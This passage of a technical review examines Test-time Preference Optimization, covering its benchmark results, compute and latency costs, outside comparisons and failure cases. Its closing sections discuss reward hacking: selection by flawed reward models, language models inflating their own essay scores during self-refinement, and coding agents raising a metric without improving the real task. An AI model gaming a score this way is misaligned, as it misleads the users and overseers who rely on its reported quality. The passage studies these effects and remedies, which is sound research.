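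The TPO results show little sign of such a fall. From D2-N5 to D5-N20, the SFT model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 33.0% to 37.8%. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 71.2% to 71.8%, only three more correct solutions out of 500, even though D5-N20 generates eight times as many answers. Only the XSTest score fell, from 90.4% to 89.6%, or about four prompts out of 450.

### More rounds or more samples

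Li and colleagues also tracked the average reward-model score of the new answers over five rounds. It rose for the SFT model, Instruct and Mistral Small. After two rounds, the SFT model had matched or passed the scores of Instruct and the DPO model under both reward models. These curves show that TPO finds answers that the reward model scores highly, as it is designed to do, but not whether people would like those answers.

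The curves show more about the effect of the rejected answer, which the revision baseline leaves out. For the SFT model, TPO scored higher than this baseline only from the second round on. Most of the first round's gain, the largest of the five, therefore did not depend on comparing a better answer with a worse one. For Instruct and Mistral Small, plain revision added little, while TPO continued to raise the scores. Comparison with a worse answer seems to matter more once a model already writes good answers.

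Li and colleagues then varied the width from 5 to 20 on HH-RLHF. Wider sampling raised scores faster, up to a plateau, but narrower sampling could reach similar scores with more rounds. Three settings reached about the same score. The table adds how much work each requires, counting two critique texts per round.

| Setting | Answers | Critique texts | Stages that must run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
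| D2-N15 | 45 | 4 | 7 |
| D3-N10 | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| D4-N5 | 25 | 8 | 13 |

The deep, narrow search (D4-N5) generates 33 texts, compared with 49 for D2-N15, but it has nearly twice as many stages that must run one after another. A user who pays for each token would prefer D4-N5, while one who has spare hardware and needs answers quickly would prefer D2-N15.

### TPO against best-of-N

If revision is worth the trouble, TPO should beat best-of-N even when best-of-N has more answers to choose from. Li and colleagues compared D2-N5, with its 15 answers, against best-of-30 and best-of-60. A GPT-4 judge preferred TPO's answer in 65.2% of comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5% with best-of-60. Li and colleagues break these averages down on their poster:

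| Dataset | TPO's win rate against best-of-30 | TPO's win rate against best-of-60 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 60.3% | 53.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 74.2% | 59.7% |

The samples were small. Li and colleagues write that they randomly selected 100 instances from the three datasets, which could mean 100 from each or 100 in total. If it was 100 from each, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for each dataset's figures and about 5.5 for the averages. The average win over best-of-60 would then just exceed its margin of error, and the Arena-Hard result would fall well within its margin. If it was 100 in total, the margin on the averages would be nearly 10 points, and only the win over best-of-30 would be clear.

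The judge's win rate had no length correction in this test either. Revision tends to lengthen answers, while best-of-N can only pick from drafts of ordinary length, so part of TPO's advantage may come from the judge's bias toward longer text.

The test also leaves out mathematics, where length matters least. Li and colleagues give no best-of-N score for MATH-500, so it isn't clear how much of the SFT model's 9.4-point gain came from revising solutions and how much from using a reward model to choose among several. A best-of-15 row in the main results would have separated the two effects for every benchmark.

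### Consistency between answers

Li and colleagues also measured what they call inference stability, the standard deviation of reward-model scores across five answers to the same question. Without TPO, the SFT model's scores varied more than those of Instruct and the DPO model, but with TPO they varied less than those of either. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is less likely to produce unexpected answers, such as harmful ones.

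The method itself partly accounts for a small spread, because revisions written from the same prompt should resemble each other whether or not the draft they revise is good. If the five answers came from a single round, their spread is weak evidence of how much answers would vary when a user asks the same question twice, because TPO would then start again from new drafts. Measuring the spread between the final answers of separate runs would test that directly.

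## Cost, tests by other groups, and where the method fails

### Compute per question

Preference training uses compute once, while TPO uses it on every question. Li and colleagues estimate that TPO uses about 9.3 PFLOPs per question with their 70-billion-parameter model, where one PFLOP is $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, and that training their DPO model uses about 72,840 PFLOPs. They give the ratio as less than 0.01% in the paper and as 0.013%, the correct figure, on their poster.

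This ratio compares one question with a training run that serves every later question. The two totals are equal after

$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800$$

questions. A service that answers one question per second would get there in a little over two hours. At 100,000 questions a day, TPO would use as much compute every day as about 13 DPO training runs. But a preference that matters for only ten questions a day would take more than two years to reach the break-even point, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. On compute alone, TPO suits rare or short-lived preferences, and training suits anything popular.

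The break-even point is approximate. The DPO model must also answer each question. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 4,096-token text from a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.6 PFLOPs. Subtracting that from TPO's compute per question moves the break-even point to about 8,400 questions. The training figure also appears to leave out the 320,000 answers that Li and colleagues sampled to make their preference pairs. At 500 tokens each, those answers would add about 22,000 PFLOPs and move the break-even point to about 11,000 questions.

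TPO's compute figure may be slightly low for texts of that length, because it covers only about fifteen texts of 4,096 tokens, enough for the fifteen answers but not the four critiques. The choice of width and depth matters far more. D5-N20 generates eight times as many answers as D2-N5, so if compute rises in proportion, the break-even point falls to about 1,000 questions.

### Waiting time

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured response times in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, to write long replies to prompts from HH-RLHF. The model took 8 seconds per reply without TPO, 90 seconds with two rounds of TPO, and 148 seconds with four. The four-round version ran out of memory on one graphics card and needed two.

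A better-equipped server would be faster. Wang and colleagues removed vLLM, the software Li and colleagues used for fast generation, because their cards had too little memory and they wanted a fair comparison with their own method. They also sampled three answers per round instead of five. If the first batch also had three, two rounds required 13 texts. Writing them one at a time, at 8 seconds each, would take 104 seconds. The measured time was 90 seconds, so the model probably wrote few of them in parallel.

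Even with full parallel generation, a two-round run has seven sequential stages. At 8 seconds each, they would take 56 seconds, or somewhat less because critiques are usually shorter than answers. That may be acceptable for a document the user collects later, but it is slow for a chat.

### Translation and coding with a small model

Wang and colleagues timed TPO as a baseline for their method, Textual Model Predictive Control (TMPC), which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. After each round, TMPC saves the passages that scored well and prompts the model to write a new full answer around them, whereas TPO gives the model advice about a whole answer.

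In one test, Wang and colleagues had the model translate passages of Chinese fiction into three languages. They trained their own reward model for this task and ran TPO for four rounds. The table gives their scores on an automatic measure of translation quality, where higher is better. All rows use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | Into English | Into Russian | Into German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
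| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| DPO | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |

TPO improved the translations into English and Russian but made those into German slightly worse. Its Russian score was the highest of any method Wang and colleagues tried with this model, including TMPC. They also measured the share of sentences they could not match between the original and the translation, which often means the model omitted or added something. TPO cut this share from 10.5% to 5.6% for English and from 4.2% to 0.7% for Russian, but raised it from 4.4% to 6.8% for German.

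TPO did less well in coding. On MBPP, a set of 500 short Python problems, it solved 48% after four rounds, compared with 61% for TMPC. Extra rounds helped only slightly. The reward was the share of each problem's tests that a program passed, so both methods chose programs using the same tests used for grading. This means neither figure is comparable with an ordinary MBPP score, but the difference of 65 problems is too large to be chance.

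The design of the critique prompt probably explains part of the gap. TMPC shows the model pieces of code that passed some of the tests. With TPO's standard prompt, the model has to infer which tests separated the chosen program from the rejected one. If every attempt passes the same number of tests, the "chosen" and "rejected" labels are meaningless. An implementer could add the test results to the prompt, as TextGrad did in its coding experiment.

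Wang and colleagues report that, for long replies, TMPC matched or beat TPO when each method made ten calls to the model, and that TPO needed about twice as many calls to do as well. Their count includes TPO's critiques and revisions but not its first answers, so it slightly understates the number of calls TPO makes.

### Newer and compressed models

Mo and colleagues compared TPO with their own method, the Textual Self-Attention Network (TSAN), in a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. TSAN gives the model several of the highest-scoring answers and asks it to analyze the merits of each, then combine them into a new answer. They estimate that TSAN uses 11.78 PFLOPs per question, about a quarter more than TPO.

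Their most useful test for judging TPO today used gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight model that was already strong without TPO. Both methods ran for five rounds.

| Benchmark | Plain model | With TPO | With TSAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 61.6 | 63.9 | 67.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 70.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Arena-Hard 2 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| XSTest | 84.5 | 86.0 | 86.3 |
| MATH-500 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
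| BeaverTails (reward) | −7.45 | −6.20 | −5.98 |
| HH-RLHF (reward) | 1.63 | 1.44 | 1.68 |

TPO's gains here are much smaller than those for the 2024 models, and the individual changes are hard to tell from chance. The loss on MATH-500 is five problems out of 500, and the gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is about one standard error. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose by almost the same amount with and without length control, so longer answers don't seem to explain the gain.

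The fall in the HH-RLHF reward is harder to explain. TPO's average should rise whenever the same reward model selects and scores the answers, and Mo and colleagues name FsfairX as their reward model throughout. TSAN also returns its best answer from all rounds, yet they report a similar fall for it with Qwen-3-Plus, from 2.47 to 1.96. A difference in how they generated or scored the answers seems a more likely cause than a failure of either method.

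Mo and colleagues reran the original comparison with 70-billion-parameter models compressed to about four bits per weight, and their baselines were far lower than those of Li and colleagues. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 24.0% on MATH-500, compared with 66.4% in the original tests. Compression probably isn't the whole reason, because Mistral Small, which Mo and colleagues don't mark as compressed in their tables, scored 27.6% instead of 57.6%. The low baselines make it hard to say how the results would carry over to a normal installation.

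In these tests, TPO still improved the SFT model on every benchmark. Three rounds of TPO raised its MATH-500 score from 22.0% to 32.0%, compared with 28.2% for TSAN. Using five rounds instead of three slightly changed the AlpacaEval 2 and BeaverTails scores and left the others unchanged.

Both groups were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune TPO than their own. Other outside tests are scarce. *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also adapts answers to preferences at test time, but it doesn't list TPO among its baselines, which are two methods that alter token probabilities and a form of best-of-N.

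### When the revisions get worse

Li and colleagues found that TPO did not help one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they ran it on HH-RLHF, the average reward of the model's new answers fell over successive rounds. They concluded that a model must follow instructions well enough to write a useful critique and act on it. They suggested that training small models on these tasks might help, but did not try it.

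Wang and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter model, and TPO clearly helped in two of their three translation directions. The results can differ partly because Li and colleagues plotted the average score of all new answers, while a user receives only the best answer in the cache. Suppose three first drafts score −3, −2 and −1, and three revisions score −6, −5 and −0.5. The average falls from −2 to about −3.8, but TPO returns the answer that scored −0.5, which is better than any first draft.

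A falling average is still a bad sign, because it means the typical revision was worse than the typical draft. Sampling more drafts might have produced a better answer. If no revision beats the best first draft, TPO returns the same answer as best-of-N but uses several times as much computation. A small model can avoid this, since TPO scored 7.7 points above best-of-60 on the Russian translations.

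The tasks also differ. In translation, the model can compare each sentence with the original and point to specific problems in its critique. HH-RLHF consists of open conversations, where a critique can easily suggest adding more detail, which may not improve the reply. Wang and colleagues also trained their reward models on data for each task, and a reward model that ranks drafts more accurately gives the policy model better examples to compare. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

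Mo and colleagues say that TSAN succeeds on this small model where TPO fails. They report that TSAN's reward score rose over the first rounds, but they rely on the original paper for TPO's failure. The evidence for TPO's decline is therefore still a single result on one dataset.

TPO already scores every answer, so a user can check for the problem with little extra work. If revisions score lower on average than first drafts on a few dozen sample questions, best-of-N is probably the better choice for that model.

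### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring, while real quality stays the same or falls. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can cause it, even if no weights change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer tends to be one that the reward model overrated.

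A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let the score be $s = q + e$, where $q$ is true quality and $e$ is the reward model's error. If both are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s,$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. More selection still helps in this model, but by less than the scores suggest. For quality to fall, the errors must be worse among the highest scores than elsewhere.

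Choosing among more answers by a flawed score can lower the quality of the chosen answer. In one experiment in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the score was accurate except among the top few percent of 60,000 answers to a prompt, where higher scores meant lower quality. As N grew, the quality of best-of-N answers rose and then fell. In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained small reward models on a larger one's judgments, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and again found cases where quality rose and then fell.

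In *From Curiosity to Caution*, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at 512 samples per question. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The researchers attribute these drops to unusual answers, which the reward model can't judge reliably and which are more likely to appear in a large sample.

To remedy this, they subtract a penalty from the score of an unusual answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and the penalty grows with the network's prediction error. This limited the fall on grade-school mathematics to 1.5 points, from 82.6% to 81.1%. In TPO, however, the same penalty might also lower the scores of good revisions, because revisions are meant to differ from what the model would normally write.

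Another remedy is soft best-of-N, which picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly random, while a very large one gives ordinary best-of-N. The developer needs some measurements of true quality to choose a good $\lambda$. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft selection helped only modestly in models that control robots, and that no single setting was best for both safety and task completion. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a variant that provably removes reward hacking but, according to the paper, may be too cautious in practice.

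### Whether TPO is affected

Nobody appears to have measured reward hacking in TPO directly. A test would track the reward score alongside human ratings or correct answers as the number of rounds grows, and look for the point where the reward keeps rising but the other measure doesn't. Li and colleagues saw no general decline between their small and large settings, but two settings are too few to show the full trend.

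The theory for best-of-N doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that all the answers come from the same distribution, and TPO changes the prompt after every round. For the same reason, the number of answers is a poor guide to the risk. The best of 15 ordinary samples ranks on average at about the 94th percentile of the model's answers. TPO also writes 15 answers, but ten of them are attempts to improve on the best so far, so it can reach scores that ordinary sampling would rarely find.

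In translation into German, best-of-60 scored 6.3 points below the plain model, while TPO lost only 1.3 points. That drop for best-of-60 looks like reward hacking, although differences in sampling settings could also contribute. In translation into Russian, best-of-60 again did worse than the plain model, while TPO did much better. The same reward model seems to have guided both methods. If so, these results suggest that revision added something useful that selection alone did not.

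### Whether written critiques protect against it

Mo and colleagues argue that a single number carries too little information and is easy to exploit, and that written feedback is richer. But in TPO, the critique only explains a ranking based on that same number, so it adds no new evidence about what people want. The policy model's own knowledge might steer the revisions away from nonsense that scores well. However, the prompt includes no instruction to question the ranking, and the model did not question it in the green-screen example.

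The closest experiment suggests that critiques alone are not a safeguard. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both author and judge of college application essays. For five rounds, the judge gave written advice and scores under a fixed rubric, and the author revised the essay. Three human graders then rated each version under the same rubric, without seeing more than one version of any essay.

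With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Human raters also found that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their ratings for depth, detail and style leveled off after one round or later declined. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and the human scores were rising towards the end.

The gap was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. A second copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones. TPO is more like that setup, because its reward model is a separate system that sees only the question and one answer. This should remove some of the inflation that Pan and colleagues found. But TPO also picks the highest-scoring answer from many, which their experiment did not do, so it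 brings back the winner's curse.

Loops that revise code to raise a numerical score have the same weakness. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues in which AI agents repeatedly rewrote programs to improve an easily computed measure of performance. In 73.8% of the runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the measure improved but performance on the real task did not. Those agents used the results of running their code, which are more reliable feedback than a reward model's score for an essay or a chat reply.
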